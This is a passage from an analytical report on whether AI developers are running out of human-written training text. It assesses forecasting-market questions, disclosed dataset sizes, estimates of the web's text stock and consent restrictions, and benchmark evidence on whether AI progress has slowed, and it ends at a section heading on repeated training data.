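The other option is to score the stock and the demand separately, without a condition. The scorer compares the estimate of 9 trillion words with later estimates of the stock, and the projected size of the largest dataset with its actual size. This shows which estimate was wrong. In the 2022 forecast, almost all of the error was in the estimate of the stock. Forecasters can also predict demand directly, as in Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021), which closed to predictions in March 2025 and has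 not yet been resolved.

Scoring stock and demand separately also has problems. Nobody can observe the stock, so an estimate of it can only be checked against another estimate, often from the same institute. Errors in the two parts can cancel out and produce the right year for the wrong reasons, or the published parts may be inconsistent. For example, at the 15.8-month doubling time, datasets would have reached the high-quality stock in late 2025, well over a year after the paper's median date, so the scorer must choose which figure to treat as the demand forecast.

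The two methods work best together. A scorer should void the date only if the trend breaks for a reason that is unrelated to text and was specified in the question in advance. The 2022 paper suggests some possible reasons, such as disrupted chip supplies or less willingness to spend. The scorer should report the scores for stock and demand in every case.

A forecasting question may depend on a condition that never comes true. Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models* (2021) asks whether the learning curve of a model that size, which plots its loss during training, will have slowed down substantially after 10¹⁴ tokens. The community forecast is 30 per cent, from 29 forecasters. Such a run would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹⁴, or 6 × 10²⁸, FLOP, about 120 times as much as Grok 4. It would also use one token per parameter where the Chinchilla rule calls for 20, so a developer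 with that much compute would have good reason to build a smaller model. The question closes in 2037 and resolves in 2050. Even if someone trains the model, resolving the question will require a numerical threshold for "substantially".

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Any Manifold user can write a question, and the author normally decides the answer. In Manifold's *We are going to start running out of data*, traders bet on the year in which data for large language models will begin to run short. In late October 2025 its nine traders had put 26 per cent on 2025, 18 per cent on 2026 and 14 per cent on 2030, and had spread the rest over the other years from 2023 onwards. The question is void if no shortage occurs, so traders cannot profit from correctly predicting that data will never run short, and the percentages are probabilities that assume a shortage. Someone who accepted them but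 saw only a 40 per cent chance of any shortage by 2030 would give 2025 about 10 per cent.

The odds also left 18 per cent on 2023 and 2024, as they had on Manifold in July, because the rules gave no way to exclude a year that had already passed. When a trader asked what "run out" meant, someone who was apparently the author replied that models would gain parameters without a proportional increase in data, making training less efficient. This describes a bottleneck but gives no threshold or source. Another trader asked whether it would still count if developers slowed the growth of their models to match the data. A real shortage would probably lead developers to do that, so the question cannot be resolved cleanly.

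Manifold's *How will the data shortage for LLM gets solved* assumes that the shortage will happen. In August 2025 traders gave 88 per cent to multimodal data (images, audio or video alongside text) and 55 per cent to synthetic data. These add up to more than 100 per cent because each option is resolved separately, even though the rules call for the "predominant" solution. Expert consensus on 1 January 2026 was to decide the outcome. When asked what would happen without a consensus, the author replied that there were still several years to settle the criterion. Meanwhile the author's own opinion had moved from multimodal to synthetic data, which shows the danger of leaving the rule until later.

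Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, runs a larger market on a plateau, Manifold's *Will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*. Traders bet on whether people will think, by the end of 2026, that deep learning had hit a wall by the end of 2025. In September 2024 the market's 164 traders put the chance at 23 per cent. Mowshowitz defines a wall as a great slowdown in the growth of underlying capabilities compared with 2021 to 2023, and he will judge the consensus himself, with a poll if necessary. Traders disagreed about whether steady but slower improvement would count. It could under his definition, but one trader called it diminishing returns and not a wall. The market can be settled cleanly only if the answer is obvious, and a Yes would not show whether data was the cause.

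A smaller market on the same theme, Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, has a worse fault. Its rules give the answer No if there was no significant progress in 2026, and Yes otherwise. Taken literally, they would count continued progress as a wall. Traders put the chance at 21 per cent, but some may have been betting on the title and others on the rules. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* warn against this kind of mismatch between a title and its resolution conditions.

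A model's sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to reach a given performance. If this falls far enough, a forecast of shortage loses one of its premises. Metaculus' *Will high-impact research on reducing the sample complexity of Large Language Model* (2023) asks whether such research on pretraining, the initial training on text, will appear before 2026. Metaculus reported a community forecast of 65 per cent in December 2024, and the forecast was 50 per cent in November 2025, with 33 forecasters. The question closed at the end of 2025 and should resolve on 1 January 2027. How clearly it resolves depends on whether "high-impact" is judged by something countable, such as citations. The Manifold question that mentions Llama 3 is stricter. It requires a method whose measured trend beats next-token prediction in runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, and a model trained with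 it that matches GPT-4. But it also requires the machine-learning community to accept the method as broadly superior, which no measurement can establish. Traders gave the question a 43 per cent chance of resolving yes.

A precise threshold doesn't help if nobody publishes the figures needed to check it. Manifold's market *End of pre-training era for language models* is about whether, before 2026, a leading model would use more compute in fine-tuning, the training after pretraining, than in pretraining. Its creator reopened the market in January 2026 because the available evidence could not settle the question. The market becomes void if the evidence is still insufficient at the end of 2026.

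The clearest questions are about figures that someone already has to publish. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes a question on whether the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta will be at least 30 per cent higher than in 2025, which anyone can check against the companies' accounts. In June 2026 traders put the chance at 87 per cent. They gave 93 per cent to another item on the list, which only the market's creator can settle because it depends on whether the creator thinks AI systems have become significantly better at operating computers since 2025.

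## How much text models have used, and how much is left

As of late 2026, the largest text dataset with a widely reported size holds 36 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates developers can effectively use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish dataset sizes for their leading models, so the largest dataset in existence could be several times bigger.

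### What developers have disclosed

Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually report how many tokens they used in pretraining. Epoch AI collected these figures up to August 2025. The table combines some of them with later figures from developers' reports.

| Model | Developer | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | Text |
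| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | Text |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | Text |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 | Text |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | Text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 2026 | 20 | Text, partly synthetic |
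| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 2026 | 45 | Text, images, audio and video |

Growth matched Epoch AI's projection for the first year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and twelve months later the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gave a total of 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Alibaba's team had collected twice as many tokens as it had for Qwen2.5. It raised the number of languages from 29 to 119 and used an image-reading model to extract trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents.

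After that, the published figures stopped rising. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two new models. This is more than twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3 but slightly below Qwen3's. Nvidia used 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra. From April 2024 to October 2026, the maximum for text rose from 15 trillion to 36 trillion, which gives an annual growth factor of

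(36 / 15)^(1 / 2.5) = 1.42

If we include Inkling's mixed total, the factor is 1.55. Epoch AI's historical curve, which grows 2.4-fold a year, would have reached about 110 trillion by October 2026, three times the largest disclosed total for text.

Some of this slowdown may reflect what developers publish rather than what they use. According to The Decoder, Alibaba said it trained Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, on considerably more data than its predecessor. If that predecessor is Qwen3, the new dataset exceeds 36 trillion tokens, but "considerably more" is too vague to calculate a growth rate.

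### What the totals count

To compare a dataset with the stock, a scorer needs the number of distinct tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* tracks this number using Epoch AI's database, but developers often report the number of tokens processed instead. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the difference. It describes training on 10 trillion tokens, then on another trillion from a more strictly filtered version of the same corpus. A last stage, mainly to let the model handle longer documents, added 0.9 trillion. The model therefore processed about 12 trillion tokens, of which at most 11 trillion were distinct.

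The figures for Llama 4 are harder to interpret. Meta announced a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens, while the model card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, gives about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. These figures don't separate text from images and video. If the mixture held little more than 30 trillion tokens, Scout must have seen some of them more than once. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and training runs of 32 trillion and 33 trillion, which would be consistent with using each piece of data once if the corpus contains no repeats.

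Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, and each developer chooses its own. *Motif 3* (2026) puts that model's training data at about 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers tested. Two totals for the same text can therefore differ by a fifth. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's corpus comes from collections that Nvidia released, so adding up different developers' datasets would count much of the text twice.

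It is also hard to tell how much of a model's training text people wrote. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives a fairly detailed breakdown. Web pages made up about 49 per cent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 per cent of the last 5 trillion, or about 9 trillion in all. But this category combines filtered human pages with synthetic ones, so the human part must be smaller by an unknown amount.

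Most developers publish less than Nvidia. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. ChatGPT classified the documentation first, and Islam and Zaman then verified every entry. The criterion for data size was met by 37 releases, but only three met the one for subject areas and two the one for languages. DeepSeek disclosed less over time, and its score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B each met only one criterion. It must have been the one for describing the stages of training, which all 41 releases met, so neither model met the one for data size.

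### Estimating the datasets of closed developers

Outsiders have to estimate the size of a closed model's dataset from its training compute. If they also know the number of parameters, they can use C = 6ND to calculate the number of tokens, D, as C/6N. The result is approximate. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI's compute figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives 19 trillion tokens, a quarter more than Meta reported.

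The number of parameters is usually secret too, so anyone making the estimate has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. This ratio affects the estimate far more than moderate errors in the compute figure do. The table shows what different assumptions imply for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumption about Grok 4 | Tokens per parameter | Tokens processed (trillions) |
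|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla ratio, with half the compute spent on pretraining | 20 | 29 |
| Chinchilla ratio, with all the compute spent on pretraining | 20 | 41 |
| Ratio similar to Llama 3-70B's, all compute | 200 | 130 |
| Ratio similar to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, all compute | 670 | 240 |

The ratio in the last row is so high because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion to process each token, and the compute formula includes only those 49 billion. Nobody outside xAI knows which assumption is closest to the truth, and the highest estimate is eight times the lowest. All four estimates are of tokens processed, which may include images, synthetic text and repeated passes.

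Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The 150 trillion figure is more than four times Qwen3's, and Epoch AI probably inferred it from training compute. OpenAI reported that the two models use about 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figures by six times these numbers gives 160 trillion and 25 trillion tokens, close to the listed values. If Epoch AI did derive the sizes from compute, any computing power that OpenAI spent on later training in reasoning would have inflated them. A scorer should therefore not treat the 150 trillion as a disclosed dataset size.

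Closed developers may nonetheless have used much more text than open ones. By the same formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer with fifty times the compute could train on a far larger dataset, so the largest disclosed dataset is best treated as a lower limit on the most text any model has used.

### How the stock has changed

Text on the web is growing more slowly than Epoch AI projected training datasets would grow. According to Common Crawl's release notes, its monthly crawls in 2025 typically covered two to three billion pages, about a billion of them at addresses it had not visited before. At Epoch AI's figures of 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, a billion pages contain 1.75 trillion tokens. A year of such crawls would add 21 trillion tokens, or 4 per cent of the 510 trillion on the indexed web, which is within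 the 0 to 10 per cent annual growth that Epoch AI assumed. This probably overstates the gain, because new addresses often lead to text that already exists elsewhere. Public code is also growing slowly. When Nvidia updated its GitHub collection with material up to September 2025, it gained 173 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what it used to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

Some of the new text is machine-written and adds nothing to the stock of human text. Epoch AI's range for the web's growth gives a rough limit on the machine-written share. Machine-written pages would make up 1 − 1/1.1⁴, or 32 per cent, of the web in late 2026 if the web grew by 10 per cent a year after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, machines wrote every added page, and no old page disappeared. The share could be higher if such pages have replaced older ones, but developers can still train on archived copies from before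 2022. The larger problem is that new pages need more filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* describes removing "batched auto-generated and templated content" to reduce the risk of model collapse.

Permission to use text has changed faster than the amount of text. The best-known audit is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), published by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces the origins of training data. *Consent in Crisis* examined 14,000 websites that supply three widely used collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the largest sources with 10,000 sites chosen at random. The audit traced restrictions over time in the sites' terms of service and in robots.txt, a file in which site owners list the pages that crawlers should not visit.

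In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, website owners used robots.txt to close off at least 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

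These restrictions reduce the stock only for developers who respect them. A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler, and it does not delete the copies that Common Crawl made before the owner changed it. Fast-growing demand also limits their effect on the exhaustion date. If C4's percentages hold for the whole web and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, obeying every robots.txt file would bring exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and obeying all terms of service would bring it forward by eight months. At the slower growth rate of the disclosed datasets, obeying the terms of service would bring it forward by about 20 months.

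Licences and private data, by contrast, give developers text that the public web does not offer. The Llama 4 model card mentions licensed data, public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Villalobos and colleagues had doubted that developers could use much text from such platforms, and it is unclear how much Meta used. The document from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) contains a statement, in the company's voice, that it does not train on data from its other products.

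### Shortages in particular languages

Text in one language can run out while text overall remains plentiful. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports warnings from Chinese experts that high-quality Chinese text is becoming scarce. According to the web survey company W3Techs, Chinese accounts for 1.3 per cent of web content and English for nearly half. The large platforms WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to forbid AI training. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance.

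If 1.3 per cent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are Chinese, it holds about 6.6 trillion Chinese tokens. Keeping the best fifth leaves 1.3 trillion distinct tokens, and training on them repeatedly might be as useful as having about 4 trillion. If a developer built a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and made a tenth of it Chinese, it would need 3.3 trillion Chinese tokens, well over twice the number of distinct tokens left after filtering. On these figures, the largest developers may already have used up the good Chinese text on the public web.

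However, both sides of this comparison are weak. W3Techs counts websites rather than words, so a site with millions of pages counts the same as a small one. Outsiders can rarely check how much Chinese text a developer uses, since only two of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for languages.

Stan says the shortage could be as limiting as the lack of advanced chips, and that it has no hardware workaround. This looks too strong as a claim about dataset size. The two largest text totals in the table of disclosed datasets, for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers, who reached them by training on many languages. The shortage is more likely to limit what models learn about topics discussed mainly in Chinese.

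### Has the text run out?

How much text is left depends on which text counts. Some owners forbid the use of their text, and much of the rest is too poor or repetitive to be worth training on. The table compares the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 with several estimates of the stock. It uses Epoch AI's central estimates, a quality filter that keeps a fifth of the web, and the Data Provenance Initiative's finding that terms of service restrict 45 per cent of C4.

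| Text that counts | Stock (trillions of tokens) | Qwen3's dataset as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All text on the indexed web | 510 | 7% |
| Text whose terms of service allow crawling | 280 | 13% |
| Text worth using, counted once | 100 | 36% |
| Text worth using whose terms allow crawling, counted once | 56 | 64% |
| Text worth using, with the value of repetition (effective stock) | 300 | 12% |
| High-quality text by the 2022 estimate, grown to 2026 | 13 | 277% |

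The shares slightly overstate how much web text has been used, because Qwen3's dataset also includes text from documents and other sources beyond ordinary web pages. They still show how people can agree on every measurement and disagree about whether text has run out. By the 2022 definition, it ran out some time ago. Qwen3's dataset exceeds the top of that estimate's range, although the estimate covers only English and the dataset does not. A developer who obeyed all terms of service and never repeated a page would now be fairly close to the limit, and would reach it in about six months at 2.4-fold growth.

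AI developers have probably not exhausted the effective stock of public human text, which is the stock Epoch AI's current projection covers. The largest disclosed text dataset would have to grow more than eightfold to reach the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens, and almost threefold to reach the low estimate of 100 trillion.

The main uncertainty is what closed developers have done in secret. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, a compute-optimal run in October 2026 would process about 110 trillion tokens. With tenfold overtraining, it would process about 350 trillion, which exceeds the central estimate of the effective stock. But nobody has reported a run of that size. The developer would also have needed to spend nearly all the compute on pretraining and use almost only human text, while developers are moving compute into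 reasoning and adding synthetic data. A probability of 5 to 10 per cent that some developer has already exhausted the effective stock seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than a model result.

If closed developers' datasets are no larger than the disclosed ones, exhaustion is still some years away. Starting from 36 trillion tokens in late 2026, datasets would reach 300 trillion in early 2029 if they grew 2.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate, or towards the end of 2032 if they grew 1.42-fold a year, as the largest disclosed dataset has. The slower rate might be a sign of scarcity. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the "increasingly limited availability" of high-quality human data. But the Kimi Team used less than half as many tokens as Alibaba had used for Qwen3, so it was short of text of the quality it wanted rather than of text overall.

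## Whether AI progress slowed

Measured AI capabilities kept rising between 2023 and late 2026, and rose more than twice as fast after September 2024 as before. It is harder to tell whether developers hit a data bottleneck. Pretraining, the kind of training that depends most on human text, seemed to bring smaller gains than expected in 2024 and early 2025, but other kinds of training more than made up for the shortfall.

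### What the measures can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers the whole period. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score and uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, but the scale is linear, so fewer points gained per year means slower progress. However, developers can train their models to do well on benchmarks, and the score doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in, so a scorer should only compare scores from the same edition.

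METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, but it has a ceiling. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, doubling roughly every four and a half months. The ECI gives a similar pace. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

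In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May it had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least three times as long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so if measured time horizons level off, the cause may be the limits of the tests rather than slower progress in the models.

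Individual benchmarks reach their ceiling even sooner. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. For the revised version, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists scores of 20 per cent for GPT-5 Pro (released in October 2025), 32 per cent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 100 per cent for the best model so far. Between the last two results, Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The benchmark can therefore no longer show whether progress has continued or stalled.

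ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best score at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same trained model produced both scores, so training data cannot explain the 37-point difference.

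### A test for a plateau

Progress has plateaued if the one-year gain in the best ECI score stays below half the earlier annual rate for twelve months in a row. The one-year gain on a given day is the best score on that day minus the best score a year earlier.

Epoch AI calculated two rates from scores as of 1 September 2026. Models without special training in reasoning gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Half the older rate is 3 points a year, and a stricter threshold would be half the newer rate, or 7 points.

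| Twelve months to | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.8 |
| 1 September 2025 | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 20.0 |
| 1 September 2026 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 |

Progress has not plateaued by either threshold. The one-year gain has been at least 10 points since September 2024. On the older trend, the best score would not have reached Claude Fable 5's 162.5 until 2029.

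The record includes one flat stretch. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, the longest lead any model has had, according to Epoch AI. In the year to mid-March 2024, the best score rose by only 0.3 points. The one-year gain stayed below 3 points until June 2024 and below 7 until September. Under a test that required only one slow year, this stretch would have counted as a plateau, just before the fastest rise in the record.

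The gain was 12.5 points in the latest year, down from 20 the year before, which included a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. For twelve weeks up to 1 September 2026, no model beat Claude Fable 5, and the best score fell 2.7 points behind the trend. Newer models have since made up the difference. Epoch AI's page on GPT-5.2 lists that model at 155 and the best model at 173. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the best model was its Pro version, which scored slightly higher, so the best score has risen about 16 points in less than a year.

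The newest results come from OpenAI's own tests. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Where progress did seem to slow

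In late 2024, news outlets ran headlines declaring that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs to keep expanding them at the old pace. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this, as many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

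GPT-4.5 did better on the ECI than its reputation suggests. It scored 137.6, about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning training and higher than any earlier model of that kind. But OpenAI's own reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. GPT-4.5 was a clear advance over GPT-4, but reasoning models had changed what buyers expected.

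A better argument that returns to pretraining were falling is that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much smaller and cheaper model, had scored 135.8 three weeks earlier, within the margin of error of the larger model's score. This suggests that size alone added little to performance, but it could also mean that Google had found better training methods.

The main evidence that data held GPT-4.5 back is Villalobos's second-hand account of what OpenAI's staff said about fresh data. But computing power was also short. *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run, so the team had to spread it over several. The bottleneck question requires reports from two developers, so it resolves as No. That result is weak evidence against a bottleneck, because developers have little reason to publicise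 such problems.

A rough calculation suggests that training GPT-4.5 did not use up the public web's text. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, that much compute corresponds to 20 trillion to 44 trillion tokens, less than half of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens on the web that are worth using. If OpenAI was short of data, it was therefore probably short of especially good or varied text.

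Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the GPT series to take less than its predecessor. The comparison covers only the final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

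Epoch AI attributes the decision mainly to the returns from post-training, the training done after pretraining. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found methods that made tripling the post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

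OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than it had, and competitors were pressing it to release something soon. Epoch AI's explanation therefore does include a shortage of data, but the shortage was of problems and exercises for post-training, which more web pages would not have supplied.

Chips were another limit. You estimates that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the GPT series' earlier trend, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. You's forecast was that no new run of that size would happen until 2027.

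These choices kept the demand for text low. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with three times the compute needs only 1.7 times as many tokens. Developers are therefore very unlikely to have run out of text in that period, unless they were already close to the limit when GPT-4 was trained.

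### What carried the gains

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can verify a proof or run code. The training requires problems with checkable answers, but not human-written solutions. The models also use more computation per answer because they first produce many intermediate tokens.

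Neither method requires much new human text. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They concluded that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The best models, for example, were solving about 25 per cent of FrontierMath problems, up from about 10 per cent at the start of the year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described these three measures best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. The fourth measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no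 acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a change.

Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Within the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer, so these measures cannot show how much each contributed.

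### Three explanations of the same record

Steady growth in capabilities does not rule out a data bottleneck. Suppose better pretraining had been adding 6 points a year to the ECI, and a shortage of text ended those gains just as reasoning training began to add 14. The index would rise by 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as before, but without the shortage it would have risen by 20. Nobody can observe how fast the index would have risen without a shortage, so the index alone cannot show whether data was limiting progress.

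Epoch AI has used the index to estimate how much of the gain came from more training compute and how much from better software. This doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because a better dataset lets a model reach the same score with less compute, which shows up in the estimate as better software.

The record of 2023 to 2026 fits at least three explanations:

- **No scarcity.** Developers had enough text. They held back on pretraining because chips were short and reasoning training was cheaper.
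- **Substitution.** Good new text was scarce, and developers replaced it with reinforcement learning, synthetic data and better methods.
- **Hidden slowdown.** Scarce text slowed the growth of general ability, while rapid gains in checkable subjects kept the averages rising.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen once developers have enough chips for much larger runs.

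| Evidence | No scarcity | Substitution | Hidden slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct human-written tokens in the largest runs | Grow with compute | Level off while synthetic data grows | Level off |
| Loss on fresh human text as compute grows | Follows the old curve | Stays near the old curve | Falls more slowly than before |
| Skills that software cannot easily check | Keep improving | Keep improving | Lag further behind mathematics and code |
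| Developers' internal comparisons of more text with more compute | Compute helps more | More human text would help, but substitutes nearly match it | More human text would help most |

Developers have most of this evidence and publish little of it. The largest disclosed text dataset has not grown since April 2025, which looks like a sign of scarcity, but the companies with the most compute do not disclose the size of their datasets.

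The WeirdML results fit a hidden slowdown, but the support is weak because there is so little early data. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence against one. It covers 43 benchmarks on which models must answer immediately, without a written chain of thought (CoT). This removes much of the benefit of extra computation per answer, so the results come closer to measuring what a model learned in training. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that rate, called their time horizon, has doubled about once a year since 2019. If a lack of text had slowed general learning, the doubling should have slowed as well.

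GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be two to four doublings in less than five months. The figure is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in some benchmarks. One calculation based on shorter tasks gave only 9.2 minutes, but even that would be more than a year's progress at the old pace. Reinforcement learning may also improve immediate answers, so the result doesn't prove that pretraining recovered, but it makes a hidden slowdown the least likely of the three explanations.

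Pretraining may already be growing again. OpenAI lists it among the bets behind GPT-6 Astra, which fits Epoch AI's forecast of a return to larger runs. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much to use as its predecessor, which may mean it is larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that it scored only 5.7 per cent higher on another index, so improvements from larger models may be getting more expensive, and the ECI does not measure price.

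OpenAI's choice for GPT-5 is probably best explained without data scarcity, because limited chips and cheap gains from post-training are enough to account for it. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff's comments about fresh data give some direct support to the substitution explanation. But the success of reasoning training is not itself evidence that text was scarce, because developers would have adopted a method that cut pretraining costs tenfold even with unlimited text.

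The next few years may not show clearly whether a data shortage is slowing progress either. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, a limit developers may reach around 2027. If compute then grew 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, compute-optimal datasets would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. To outside observers, that slowdown would look much like a shortage of text.

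## What experiments show about training when new text is short

A model can keep improving for some time after its developer runs out of new text. In experiments with deliberately small datasets, several passes over the same text were worth three to five times as much as one pass, and better training methods multiplied that value by about two to four. Synthetic text helped when researchers mixed it with human text. Most of these experiments used datasets thousands of times smaller than the largest in use, and the gains from a fixed amount of text eventually level off.

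### What a repeated token is worth

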